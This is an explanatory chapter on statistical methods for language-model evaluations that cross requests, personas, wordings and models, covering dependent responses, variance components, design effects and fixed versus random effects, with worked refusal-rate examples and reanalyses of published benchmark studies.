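# Statistical design for behavioural evaluations that cross prompts, personas and models

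## What is a crossed evaluation, and why are its responses dependent?

A behavioural evaluation of a language model tests what the model does, not how it works inside. Testers send the model a set of requests and score each response, for instance as compliance or refusal. In a crossed evaluation, they combine every request with every level of at least one other factor, such as the phrasing of the request, the kind of person who seems to be asking, or the model that answers. Safety researchers like these designs because they hold the request constant while something else changes. However, many responses then share a request or a supposed user, which makes them dependent, while the simplest statistical formulas assume that responses are independent.

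### A table of responses

An evaluation's data fit in a table. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes a "response matrix" with one row per model, one column per item and a score in each entry. An item is one request, question or scenario, however it is worded. In a test of resistance to attack, for example, the columns are attack prompts and each entry is marked safe or unsafe.

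When an evaluation presents the same item in several forms, each response needs more than two labels. A fuller table has one row per response and five labels: the item, the wording (one phrasing or template for the item), the persona (an identity stated in the prompt), the model, and the repeat (which numbers the responses to exactly the same input). The score y(i, w, p, m, r) is for the response to item i in wording w under persona p from model m on repeat r.

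In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a table of this kind with 97 questions from an online forum on eating disorders. They gave each of three models every question 17 times, once alone and once with each of 16 short user biographies that varied race, gender and body mass index, for 1,649 inputs per model. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), a smaller study of mental-health advice, crosses 50 questions with three versions of the user's stated identity and also runs each combination three times, for 450 responses.

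### Crossed and nested factors

Two factors are crossed when every level of one is combined with every level of the other. Wang and colleagues crossed questions with biographies by presenting each question with all 16 biographies. One factor is nested in another when each of its levels occurs within a single level of the other. Model versions are nested in model families, since GPT-4o, for example, occurs only in the GPT family. Repeats are also nested, because their numbering is arbitrary. The third response to one question has no special connection to the third response to another.

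Many real designs are only partly crossed. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied how often models refuse harmless classification tasks, using 15 personas, nine wordings, three tasks and 16 models. The personas and wordings make 135 combinations per text. Running them all was too expensive, so the researchers drew ten variations per text at random, keeping personas and wordings balanced. Every model received the same inputs, so model is fully crossed with text. The texts are nested in tasks, since a sentence pair from the logical-inference task never appears in the politeness task.

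### Two kinds of persona

The word "persona" covers two manipulations. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, distinguish role-playing, in which the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, in which it belongs to the user. For example, "You are a nurse" is an instruction about how the model should behave, while "I am a nurse" is information about the user.

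Wang and colleagues used user personas. They put the biography in the user's message, where a real user might mention such things, rather than in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas to adopt as roles. They also included 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" to control for changes in phrasing, and the personas produced more variation than the paraphrases in every model and dataset. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used templates closer to role-playing, in which the model is asked how, for example, a Muslim person would label a text, and is told nothing about who is asking. A refusal may be unequal treatment of a customer when the persona describes the user, but it may only be a refusal to play the part when the model is asked to adopt the persona.

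### A running example

In an invented refusal evaluation, one model answers 100 borderline requests, such as how to open a car without its key or which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Each request has one wording. A line at the start of the user's message gives the user one of ten personas, such as a nurse, a locksmith, a parent or a student. The testers send each of the 1,000 combinations of request and persona five times, always in a new conversation, with the model set so that its responses can vary between repeats. Each response counts as either compliance or refusal, and the model complies in 1,000 of the 5,000 responses, a rate of 20%.

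The design crosses items with personas and nests repeats within each combination. Each item accounts for 50 responses and each persona for 500. The testers could later add further models or a second condition, such as a new system prompt, and this would only add rows to the table.

To measure how precise the 20% compliance rate is, we usually start from the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If compliance is scored as 1 and refusal as 0, the mean is 0.2. A fifth of the scores are 0.8 above the mean and the rest are 0.2 below it, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. For yes/no data, the variance always equals p(1 − p), where p is the rate. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which here is 0.4.

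People often confuse the standard error with the standard deviation. The standard deviation describes the spread of the data, while the standard error describes the precision of their mean (Habibzadeh, 2025, *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*). If the 5,000 responses were independent, the standard error would be the square root of 0.16/5,000, which is 0.0057, or 0.57 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 18.9% to 21.1%. If the whole evaluation were repeated many times, intervals built this way would contain the true rate 95% of the time.

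Comparisons between conditions often use odds instead of rates. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% compliance rate means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one compliance for every four refusals. An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another. Suppose the model complies in 150 of the 500 responses under the nurse persona and in 100 of the 500 under the student persona. The odds are 0.43 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 1.7.

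The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. For a rate of 20% it is ln 0.25 = −1.39, and for the nurse's 30% it is −0.85. The gap between the two personas on the logit scale is 0.54, which is the logarithm of the odds ratio. Statisticians use the logit because it can take any value, so a regression can add up effects on that scale without predicting a rate below 0 or above 1. How much a gap of 0.54 changes the rate depends on the baseline. It raises a rate of 20% to 30%, but a rate of 2% only to about 3.4%.

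### Where the dependence comes from

The standard error above divides by 5,000, which treats every response as independent evidence. Two responses are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The responses in the running example are dependent. A model that explains to a nurse how to open a locked car will probably explain it to a parent too, because the request is mild whoever makes it.

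In a simplified case, half the items have a compliance rate of 5%, the other half have a rate of 35%, and personas make no difference. The average is still 20%. But if the model complies once with an item whose type is unknown, the item is probably from the 35% half, and the chance of compliance on the next response to that item rises from 20% to 31%. After a refusal, it falls to 17%. The two responses are dependent because they share the item's difficulty, even though neither affects the other.

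Real refusal data show strong dependence between responses to the same prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four randomness settings. A second model, acting as judge, labelled 83.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses as refusals, 10.9% as partial compliance and 5.9% as full compliance. If the 20 labels for each prompt were independent draws from that mixture, only about 2.5% of prompts would receive the same label every time, but 68% did. The paper emphasises the other 32%, but the 68% matters more for error bars because, on most prompts, repeated responses added little information to the first.

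Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, identify the same problem in tests of skill. In their example, three models each answer 25 programming questions three times, which gives 225 scores. They name variability between questions as the main complication in analysing these scores.

Responses to different requests are also dependent when they share a persona. If the model complies more readily with nurses, its compliance rate rises on many requests at once, so the 500 responses under the nurse persona are correlated. The size of the effect depends on the persona. Wang and colleagues scored the safety of each response from 0 to 100% and found gender and race gaps that were mostly below five points. But biographies with a low body mass index drew safer responses than those with a high one, by about 15 points in two models and 25 points in the third. Swapping one such biography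 for another could noticeably change the results of an evaluation that uses only a handful of them.

A particular combination can also have its own effect. A nurse who asks about lethal doses of a painkiller may get an answer that could not be predicted from the nurse persona or the painkiller question alone. The five repeats of a combination share this effect as well as all the others. Repeats are needed to detect it, because with one response per combination it can't be distinguished from chance. *DEPART* (2026) compares seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages. It has only one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language, so its statistical model leaves out the three-way interaction.

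### Repeats at temperature zero

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same input gives the same response every time, and five repeats are five copies of one response. The 5,000 lines of the running example would then hold about 1,000 distinct results, but the formula would still divide by 5,000.

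The copies are not always identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the remaining variation to server load. A busy server processes more requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so rounding produces slightly different sums. These differences seldom matter. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of token probabilities on several kinds of chip, finds that they are negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant only between about 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature zero, the choice of token changes only when two tokens are nearly tied, but one changed token can change the rest of the response.

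Larsen found that at temperature zero, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across five seeds. The judge's inconsistency alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes for one model. At temperature 1.0, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. Repeats at temperature zero are therefore almost worthless, since they mostly measure the serving hardware and the judge. Repeats at a higher temperature help estimate how often the model complies with a given item under a given persona, but they provide no information about other items.

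### Fixed and random effects

Statistical models handle these shared influences by giving each factor an effect of one of two types.

A fixed effect is the effect of a factor whose specific levels the testers want to study. If they want to know whether this model favours nurses over students, they estimate a separate effect for each of those personas.

A random effect is the effect of a factor whose levels are treated as a sample from a larger population. The 100 requests represent all borderline requests of their kind, so the analyst assumes that their effects follow a distribution, usually normal with mean zero, and estimates its variance.

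Kuhn and Couch treat their questions as random and their three models as fixed. This is the common choice, though it is debatable which factors should be random and which fixed.

### The same problem in older fields

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have worked with crossed data for decades. In a typical experiment, many subjects respond to many words. *To transform or not to transform*, which reanalyses reaction times from such experiments, treats both the participants and the English words as random samples from their populations. Words are treated this way for the same reason as requests, which is that researchers want conclusions that extend beyond the items they tested. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* gives the example of a researcher who studies reasoning with syllogisms and wants conclusions about syllogisms in general, not just the few in the booklet. Consumer research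 also produces crossed data. In *Nutri-Score and Nutrition Facts Panel through the Eyes of the Consumer*, 398 people judged the same 20 products, and the paper describes a "twofold violation" of independence, by participant and by product.

*How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* includes a toy dataset with both crossing and nesting. Twelve bilingual participants each read the same 20 texts, so participants and texts are crossed. Each text belongs to one of four conditions, defined by language (first or second) and topic (familiar or unfamiliar), so texts are nested in conditions, with five texts in each.

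Biostatisticians work with nested data more often than crossed data. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a guide for nursing research, uses the hypothetical example of a patient, John, with five emergency visits in a year and another, Roopa, with one. John's visits form a cluster, a group of observations with a common source, and an analysis that ignores this gives John five times as much weight as Roopa.

Items correspond fairly directly to words, and personas or models to subjects. A combination of item and persona is like a patient, and its repeats are like the patient's visits. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares 40 prompts put to one model in a single session to 40 sentences read by one participant.

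The comparison with human participants fails in two places. A person who sees the same question twice remembers it, gets bored, or tries to be consistent. A model that receives the question in a new conversation has no trace of the earlier one, so testers can repeat an input as often as they like and put every item under every persona without one trial affecting the next. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that such responses may be independent draws from the model's output for that prompt, but warns against treating 1,000 completions as 1,000 participants. All 1,000 come from one system. Repetition also depends on the testers' own software. Lin points out that some research pipelines store replies and return them for identical queries, in which case repeating the query produces no new response.

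The other failure is that changing a persona's wording changes the persona, whereas a patient remains the same patient however the clinic describes him. "I'm a nurse" and "I've worked on a hospital ward for twenty years" may describe the same woman, but they are different inputs to the model and can affect its responses differently. A persona also doesn't isolate the trait in its label. The biographies in Wang and colleagues' study, which another language model wrote, also mention hobbies, music or pets, and 70% of them contain an explicit sign of an eating disorder.

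## What goes wrong when the dependence is ignored?

Suppose the testers in the running example report a compliance rate of 20% with a standard error of 0.57 percentage points. Other testers who write 100 new requests and ten new personas will often get a rate well outside the resulting confidence interval. Psychologists had the same problem decades ago in experiments with word lists, and their explanation applies here almost unchanged.

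### Coleman's nouns and verbs

The psychologist E. B. Coleman described the problem in 1964, and Herbert H. Clark made it famous in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells Coleman's thought experiment, in which two experimenters compare how well people handle nouns and verbs.

Suppose that people type nouns and verbs equally quickly on average. Two experimenters each pick some nouns and verbs at random and time participants typing them. The first experimenter's nouns happen to include many short, familiar words, so her participants type the nouns significantly faster. The second experimenter's list happens to favour the verbs, and his result is significant too. Both could repeat their experiments with the same words and new participants and get the same results, because the words on each list really do differ, but neither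 would learn whether nouns or verbs are quicker to type in general.

Two random lists of words often differ noticeably in average typing time by chance. If typing times vary between words with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the average for 20 random words has a standard deviation of 50/√20, or about 11 milliseconds. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 16 milliseconds. With enough participants, experimenters can measure a gap of that size precisely enough for it to be statistically significant.

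Clark objected that researchers treated words as a fixed effect while generalising to the whole language. They accounted for how results might differ with other people, but not with other words.

More participants make the problem worse. Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, imagine many laboratories that each choose their own pictures of landscapes and houses and time how fast people recognise the landscapes. Each laboratory also compares response times for pictures with an odd and an even file size in bytes. With enough participants, and an analysis that averages over the pictures, almost every laboratory finds a significant effect of file size, half of them with faster responses to the even files and half with faster responses to the odd ones. If the laboratories treated the pictures as random, only about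 5% would find a significant effect.

Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable to this problem because everyone uses the same items. If one model beats another because the selection of questions happened to favour it, every laboratory that reruns the benchmark will reproduce the result.

### By-subject tests, by-item tests and min F′

Psychologists of Clark's time mostly used F tests, which divide the variation between conditions by the variation expected by chance. A larger F is stronger evidence of a difference. For the by-subject test, F1, the analyst averages each participant's times over the nouns and over the verbs, then checks whether the difference is consistent across participants. Since everyone sees the same words, a list whose nouns happen to be easy shifts everyone's difference in the same direction, which looks like consistency in the test. For the by-item test, F2, the analyst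 averages each word's times over the participants and compares the nouns with the verbs. This accounts for chance variation among words but not among participants.

Clark recommended a single test that allows for both, called the quasi-F or F′. It was laborious to compute, so he also gave a lower bound that needs only the two simpler results:

min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

Suppose 20 participants each type the same 20 nouns and 20 verbs, with F1 = 8 and F2 = 5. Both are significant, with p-values of about 0.01 and 0.03. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.) Min F′ is 40/13, or about 3.1, which has a p-value of about 0.08. The evidence is weaker than either test suggests because the participants and the words both add random variation.

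Many researchers skipped min F′ and instead required both F1 and F2 to be significant. Simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) had already shown that this rule can produce too many false positives. F1 or F2 alone could produce at least ten times the intended number in extreme cases. Min F′ closely approximated F′, but both missed real effects too often when items varied little or the effect was similar for all subjects.

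Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) objected in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that researchers had misunderstood Clark. They said Clark had never recommended the two-test rule, and that F1 alone was correct in many experiments. If the experimenter matches the items in the two conditions, or counterbalances them so that every item appears in both, chance differences between items no longer favour one condition.

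Counterbalancing doesn't solve every problem, since an effect can be present for some items and absent for others. *A further look at the "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) discusses that case and experiments in which researchers can only partly match items. The objection still matters for crossed evaluations because they are counterbalanced by design. Dependence therefore affects a comparison between two personas differently from how it affects an overall compliance rate.

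### The variance of the compliance rate

To find the correct standard error for the running example, we write each score as a sum:

y(i, p, r) = μ + a(i) + b(p) + c(i, p) + e(i, p, r)

Here μ is the overall rate, a(i) is the effect of item i, b(p) is the effect of persona p, and c(i, p) is the extra effect of that combination. The residual e(i, p, r) is the chance variation between repeats. We treat items and personas as random samples and assume that a, b, c and e are uncorrelated.

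The average score is then μ plus the average of each kind of effect. The variance of an average of n independent effects is their variance divided by n, and the variances of uncorrelated terms add up. With I items, P personas and R repeats, this gives:

Var(mean) = σ²(item)/I + σ²(persona)/P + σ²(item × persona)/(I × P) + σ²(residual)/(I × P × R)

Each σ² is a variance component. In the running example, the item component is 0.04, so the standard deviation of compliance rates between items is 20 percentage points. It is about 6 points between personas and 10 points for the combinations. The four components add up to 0.16, the total variance of a yes/no score with a 20% compliance rate.

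| Source | Variance component | Number averaged | Contribution to variance of mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Item | 0.04 | 100 | 0.000400 |
| Persona | 0.004 | 10 | 0.000400 |
| Item × persona | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.000010 |
| Residual | 0.106 | 5,000 | 0.000021 |
| Total | 0.16 | | 0.000831 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.000831, or 2.9 percentage points, about five times the naive figure. The 95% confidence interval widens from 18.9–21.1% to 14.3–25.7%. Personas contribute as much to the variance as items do, because their variance component is a tenth as large but there are a tenth as many of them.

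More repeats barely help, because they reduce only the residual variance's contribution to the standard error, which is already tiny. If the testers send each combination 50 times instead of five, they collect 45,000 more responses, but the standard error only falls from 2.88 to 2.85 points. With a single response per combination, it would be 3.0.

Adding items helps more, but the standard error is 2.1 points with 1,000 items and cannot fall below 2.0, the square root of 0.0004, however many are added. If the model happens to comply unusually often with the ten personas chosen, they will raise the compliance rate on new items as well as old ones. Only adding new personas can average out this effect.

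We run into the same problem as Coleman's experimenters if we divide the 100 requests into two arbitrary halves, for example by whether they contain an odd or even number of letters. The true difference in compliance is zero. The naive standard error of the difference is 1.1 points, but the actual standard error is 4.2, almost all of it from variation between items. A naive test at the 5% level would therefore find a significant difference about 59% of the time. With 50 repeats per combination, this would rise to about 86%.

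The naive formula gives about the right standard error for a comparison between two named personas, as Raaijmakers and colleagues would expect. The nurse and the student make the same 100 requests, so the item effects cancel when we subtract one rate from the other. Only the combinations and the residual remain, so the variance of the difference is 2 × (0.01/100 + 0.106/500) = 0.000624. The standard error is therefore 2.5 points, the same as the naive formula gives.

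The agreement is a coincidence because two mistakes offset each other. The naive formula wrongly includes the variance between items, but it also divides the variance of the combinations by 500 responses when each persona has only 100 combinations. With 50 repeats, the mistakes no longer balance, and the naive standard error is 0.8 points when the correct one is 1.6. The combination effects matter because they make the gap between nurse and student differ from item to item. A regression can represent this variation with random slopes.

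### The design effect

When responses share only one factor, a shorter formula gives the inflation of the variance. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark that compares the cultural values of 20 models, credit it to the survey statistician Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of responses in each group, and ρ is the correlation between two responses in the same group, which equals the share of the total variance σ² that lies between groups. The variance between groups is therefore ρσ², and the variance within them is (1 − ρ)σ². With G groups, the variance of the mean is ρσ²/G + (1 − ρ)σ²/(Gn), which equals the naive variance, σ²/(Gn), multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

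If items were the only shared factor in the running example, ρ would be 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. Each item has 50 responses, so the design effect would be 1 + 0.25 × 49 = 13.25, and the standard error would be √13.25 times the naive one, or 2.1 points. If personas were the only shared factor, ρ would be 0.025, but each persona has 500 responses, so the design effect would be about 13.5. A small correlation can therefore inflate the standard error as much as one ten times larger if the groups are big enough.

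With both factors and their combinations included, the variance is 26 times the naive value, so the 5,000 responses are about as informative as 190 independent ones.

A common remedy is to average the responses to each item and calculate the standard error from the item averages. Didenko and colleagues take the scenario as their unit of analysis and cite Miller, who recommends this calculation. In the running example, this would give 100 averages and a standard error of 2.1 points, which is much better than 0.57 but still too small. If the sampled personas happen to score high, they raise all 100 averages together, so the differences between the averages don't reflect it. The by-item test fails to account for unusual participants for the same reason.

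### Counting mangoes with GPT-4

Ball and colleagues tested whether language models are as sensitive to incidental choices as Coleman's word lists would suggest. They asked GPT-4, a leading model at the time, to do simple tasks such as counting how often "mango" appears in a random list of mangoes and peaches. They used lists of five different lengths and ran 500 trials for each version of the task.

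GPT-4 counted correctly in 61.2% of trials with 15-word lists when the question came before the list and in 88.6% when it came after. The usual margin of error for 61.2% with 500 trials is about four points, much smaller than this difference. Accuracy also varied with the words used. With 20-word lists, it was 48.2% for mangoes and peaches but 29.6% for airedales and aspidistras. Even in multiplication, GPT-4 was right in 80% of trials when the four-digit number came before the two-digit one and in 69% when it came after.

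Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin of error is only a lower bound on the uncertainty. It accounts for variation from drawing random lists, but not from the choice of wording or of the things to count. If the experimenters had run 50,000 trials with one wording, they would have reported a very precise accuracy that someone using another wording could not have reproduced.

The accuracy figures are dated, since GPT-4 is an old model and the prompts didn't ask it to reason step by step. We also can't work out the correct margin from this study, because two wordings are enough to show that wording matters but far too few to estimate how much accuracy varies across all reasonable wordings. Moving the question to the end of the list may also be a larger change than most paraphrases.

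### GSM-Symbolic, tested again

A more recent dispute concerns GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each one 50 ways to make 5,000 variants. They reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the variants than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

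Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, all with open weights and between 2 and 27 billion parameters. For each one, they fitted a logistic mixed model, a regression for yes/no outcomes with fixed and random effects. It had a fixed effect for variant versus original and a random intercept for each template, since some problems are harder than others in every version. They then bootstrapped the templates by drawing 100 at random with replacement and refitting the regression, and repeated this 2,000 times to see how much the estimate varied.

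Only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, and all eight were drops. But 20 tests at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average if no model had changed. The researchers therefore also applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next smallest by 19, and so on. Only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant. The next smallest p-value rose from 0.013 to 0.25.

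Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 12 percentage points. A model that is less accurate with large numbers could do worse on the variants without having memorised the originals. When Długosz and colleagues added number size to the regression, four of the eight drops were no longer significant.

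The accuracy figures suggest that ignoring dependence hides significant changes here rather than creating false positives. Only two of the 20 changes are significant in a simple comparison of two independent proportions, calculated from the published accuracies. More are significant in the mixed model because it compares each variant with its own original, which removes most of the variation between problems, as matching does in the argument of Raaijmakers and colleagues. Mirzadeh and colleagues based their conclusion on how consistent the drops were across models, so the 12 non-significant results don't refute it directly.

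Those 12 results also don't show that performance held steady. Each comparison has only 100 responses to the original problems, one per problem, and 50 variants of each problem can't make up for that. Every significant drop was at least 6.9 points. A drop of 6.7 points in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 was not significant, and the 95% interval for its odds ratio ran from 0.34 to 1.04. That range includes both no change and a fall of almost two-thirds in the odds of a correct answer. The test could detect large drops but would usually miss drops of three or four points.

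The same caution applies to the follow-up experiments, in which Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompt formats on the eight models with significant drops. In five of those models, the drop was no longer significant under any of the four formats. Some of this is to be expected, because models selected for a significant drop will tend to include those with an unlucky first result, whose drops will tend to shrink in a second test whatever the format.

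Testing each model separately also ignores the pattern across models. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 points. If the models were independent and each was equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this lopsided would happen about once in 25,000 tries. But the models are not independent, because they all answered the same 100 originals and the same variants, and several belong to the same family. If the originals happen to be easier than typical versions of the same problems, perhaps because their numbers are smaller, every model's accuracy will tend to drop on the variants.

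The p-values imply a standard error of very roughly 3.5 points for a typical model's change. If the changes of any two models have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average over 20 models is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7 times what it would be under independence (the design effect). The standard error of the average is then 2.0 points, and the drop of 5.3 points is clearly significant. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is 3.0 points and the drop falls just short of significance.

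Długosz and colleagues do not estimate this correlation, so their results do not show whether there is a general drop. A joint analysis of all 20 models could estimate the correlation from the same responses, but it would still have to separate the effect of larger numbers from the effect of unfamiliar problems.

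## Which factors are samples and which are fixed?

The standard error of 2.9 points in the running example treats both the 100 requests and the ten personas as random samples. That choice depends on what the testers want to claim, not on the 5,000 responses. If they want to report how the model treats these ten kinds of user, the personas are fixed, because anyone repeating the evaluation for the same purpose would use the same ten. If they want to report how it treats users in general, the personas are a sample, and another team could reasonably pick ten others.

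Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* defines a factor as fixed if its levels must stay the same for a new study to count as a replication. A factor is random if a replication could use different levels without changing the research question.

### One set of responses, four claims

Treating the ten personas as fixed removes σ²(persona)/P from the variance of the compliance rate, because their average effect becomes part of the rate the testers want to know. The item-persona term stays, because new requests would form new combinations with the same personas. The variance falls from 0.000831 to 0.000431 and the standard error from 2.9 to 2.1 points.

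The testers could also treat the requests as fixed, for example to report how often the model complied with this particular list. If the requests and personas are both fixed, the only random variation left is between repeats.

| The claim covers | Requests | User personas | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| These requests, these personas | fixed | fixed | 0.5 points | 19.1–20.9% |
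| Requests like these, these personas | random | fixed | 2.1 points | 15.9–24.1% |
| These requests, users in general | fixed | random | 2.1 points | 15.9–24.1% |
| Requests like these, users in general | random | random | 2.9 points | 14.3–25.7% |

The estimate is 20% in every row, and each interval is correct for its own claim. The two middle rows agree only because items and personas contribute equally to the variance in this example. The naive standard error of 0.57 points is much too small for a claim about requests or users in general. It is slightly too large for a claim about this exact list, because it counts the differences between requests as noise.

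### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the specific questions in the benchmark, so it treats items as fixed. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark, so it treats items as random.

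Keller and colleagues compared three ways of estimating these quantities, using simulated data and the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. One benchmark was GPQA-Diamond, which *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) describes as 198 multiple-choice questions at PhD level in biology, physics and chemistry. The others were BIG-Bench Hard, which contains varied reasoning tasks, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite.

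The simplest method is to average the scores on the n questions and divide their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error. A "regression-free" method also uses averages, but it takes several trials per question and calculates the standard error differently for the two kinds of accuracy. The third method is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which Keller and colleagues use to estimate generalized accuracy. The logistic mixed model that Długosz and colleagues fitted is also a GLMM.

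A chart in NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. They give similar accuracies but confidence intervals of different widths. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gives unnecessarily wide intervals, much wider than those from the regression-free method. For generalized accuracy, the simple average's intervals are valid but the widest, followed by the regression-free method's and then the GLMM's. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they account for the selection of questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

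An invented example shows where most of these differences come from. Suppose a model answers 70% of 198 questions correctly, so the variance of a single score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.15 lies between questions, because some are harder than others, and 0.06 lies within questions, because the model doesn't always give the same answer. With one answer per question, the simple average has a standard error of √(0.21/198), or 3.3 points. If the model answers each question ten times, the variance within questions falls to 0.006 per question. The standard error for generalized accuracy is √(0.156/198), or 2.8 points, and more repeats would hardly reduce it further. For benchmark accuracy, the variance between questions doesn't matter, so the standard error is √(0.006/198), or 0.6 points.

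The GLMM gains its extra precision by assuming more about the data. A GLMM usually assumes that question difficulties follow a normal distribution on the logit scale, and that responses are independent once the model and the question are known. The simplest form also assumes that each question is equally hard, relative to the others, for every model. If these assumptions are roughly right, the GLMM can give a more precise estimate than an average can from the same answers. But a benchmark with many trivial questions, many nearly impossible ones and few in between would violate the normality assumption, and the GLMM's narrower interval might then be too narrow. NIST therefore limits its favourable results to GLMMs that are "well specified", and points out that they provide some ways to check their assumptions.

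One such check is to look at the estimated difficulty of each question. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, while the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the estimated difficulty. For generalized accuracy, "similar questions" must therefore mean questions with a similar share of chemistry. A population with less chemistry would have higher average accuracy, and no standard error calculated from the benchmark would account for that difference.

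The GLMM also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models scored about 83% on average on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which tests whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, models answered each question in the table task more consistently, but their performance varied more between questions. With the same number of questions, generalized accuracy is therefore less certain for the table task, so its testers should write more questions. Repeats would be more useful for the logic task.

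### Items

Testers almost always want to treat items as random, since few people care only about a particular set of 100 requests. The exception is when the evaluation includes every item of interest. If a policy forbids help with 20 named procedures and the evaluation covers all 20, there are no others to generalise to, and a standard error that treats the 20 as a sample would be too large.

But most sets of items are convenience samples, made up of whatever the testers thought of or could find. For example, Wang and colleagues' questions may be typical of the forum they came from, but people may word the same kind of question differently when they ask a chatbot in private.

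A random effect for items accounts for luck in which items the testers chose from a population, but not for a tendency to choose items of a particular kind. If the testers in the running example mostly thought of mild requests, the 20% compliance rate is too high for borderline requests in general. More requests from the same testers would narrow the interval around that rate without moving it closer to the true value.

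Convenience samples also tend to contain near-duplicates. Suppose the 100 requests cover 20 topics with five requests each, such as five questions about locks, and half of the item variance of 0.04 lies between topics. Items then contribute 0.02/20 + 0.02/100 = 0.0012 to the variance of the mean, three times as much as 100 unrelated requests would. With personas fixed, the standard error rises from 2.1 to 3.5 points. Testers can allow for this by recording each request's topic and adding a random effect for topics, but only if they notice the grouping.

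### Wordings

Researchers who give a model several wordings of an item usually want to know how the model responds to the request, however a user phrases it, so wording is a natural random factor. But this only makes sense if the wordings are interchangeable, meaning that they ask the same thing and deserve the same response.

Lin compares such wordings to what psychologists call parallel forms, different versions of a test that should give the same person the same score. Two of Lin's examples show that it can be hard to decide which wordings qualify. In one, from Oh and Demberg, models' moral judgements changed dramatically when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". The label has nothing to do with the moral question, so the two versions are interchangeable and the difference in judgements is measurement error. In the other, from Shapira and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy on a test of false beliefs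 fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. That is a serious failure, but an object on a box is normally in plain view, which matters in a question about what somebody knows, so the two versions are better treated as different items.

The same problem arises with refusals. A user who asks "How do I open my car without the key?" says that the car is theirs, while one who asks "How do I open a car without its key?" doesn't. If the model helps only the first user, that may be sensible. An analyst who treats the two prompts as random wordings of one item would record the difference as noise and average the refusal rate for owners with the rate for people who might be thieves. One way to avoid this is to ask people who haven't seen the results whether both prompts have the same ideal response.

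Each request in the running example has only one wording. This is less of a problem if the testers phrased each request independently. Some phrasings will then raise compliance and others will lower it, and these effects are part of the item variance of 0.04, which the standard error already includes. But if all 100 requests use the same template, such as "Explain step by step how to…", the template's effect is the same in every response, and the standard error includes none of it. The position of the question in Ball and colleagues' counting task has a shared effect of this kind.

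### Personas

Personas can be fixed or random depending on why the testers chose them. An audit for discrimination starts from a list of protected groups, often taken from the law, and has to report on each of them. A result for religions in general can't replace one for Muslims, so the testers should treat the groups as fixed.

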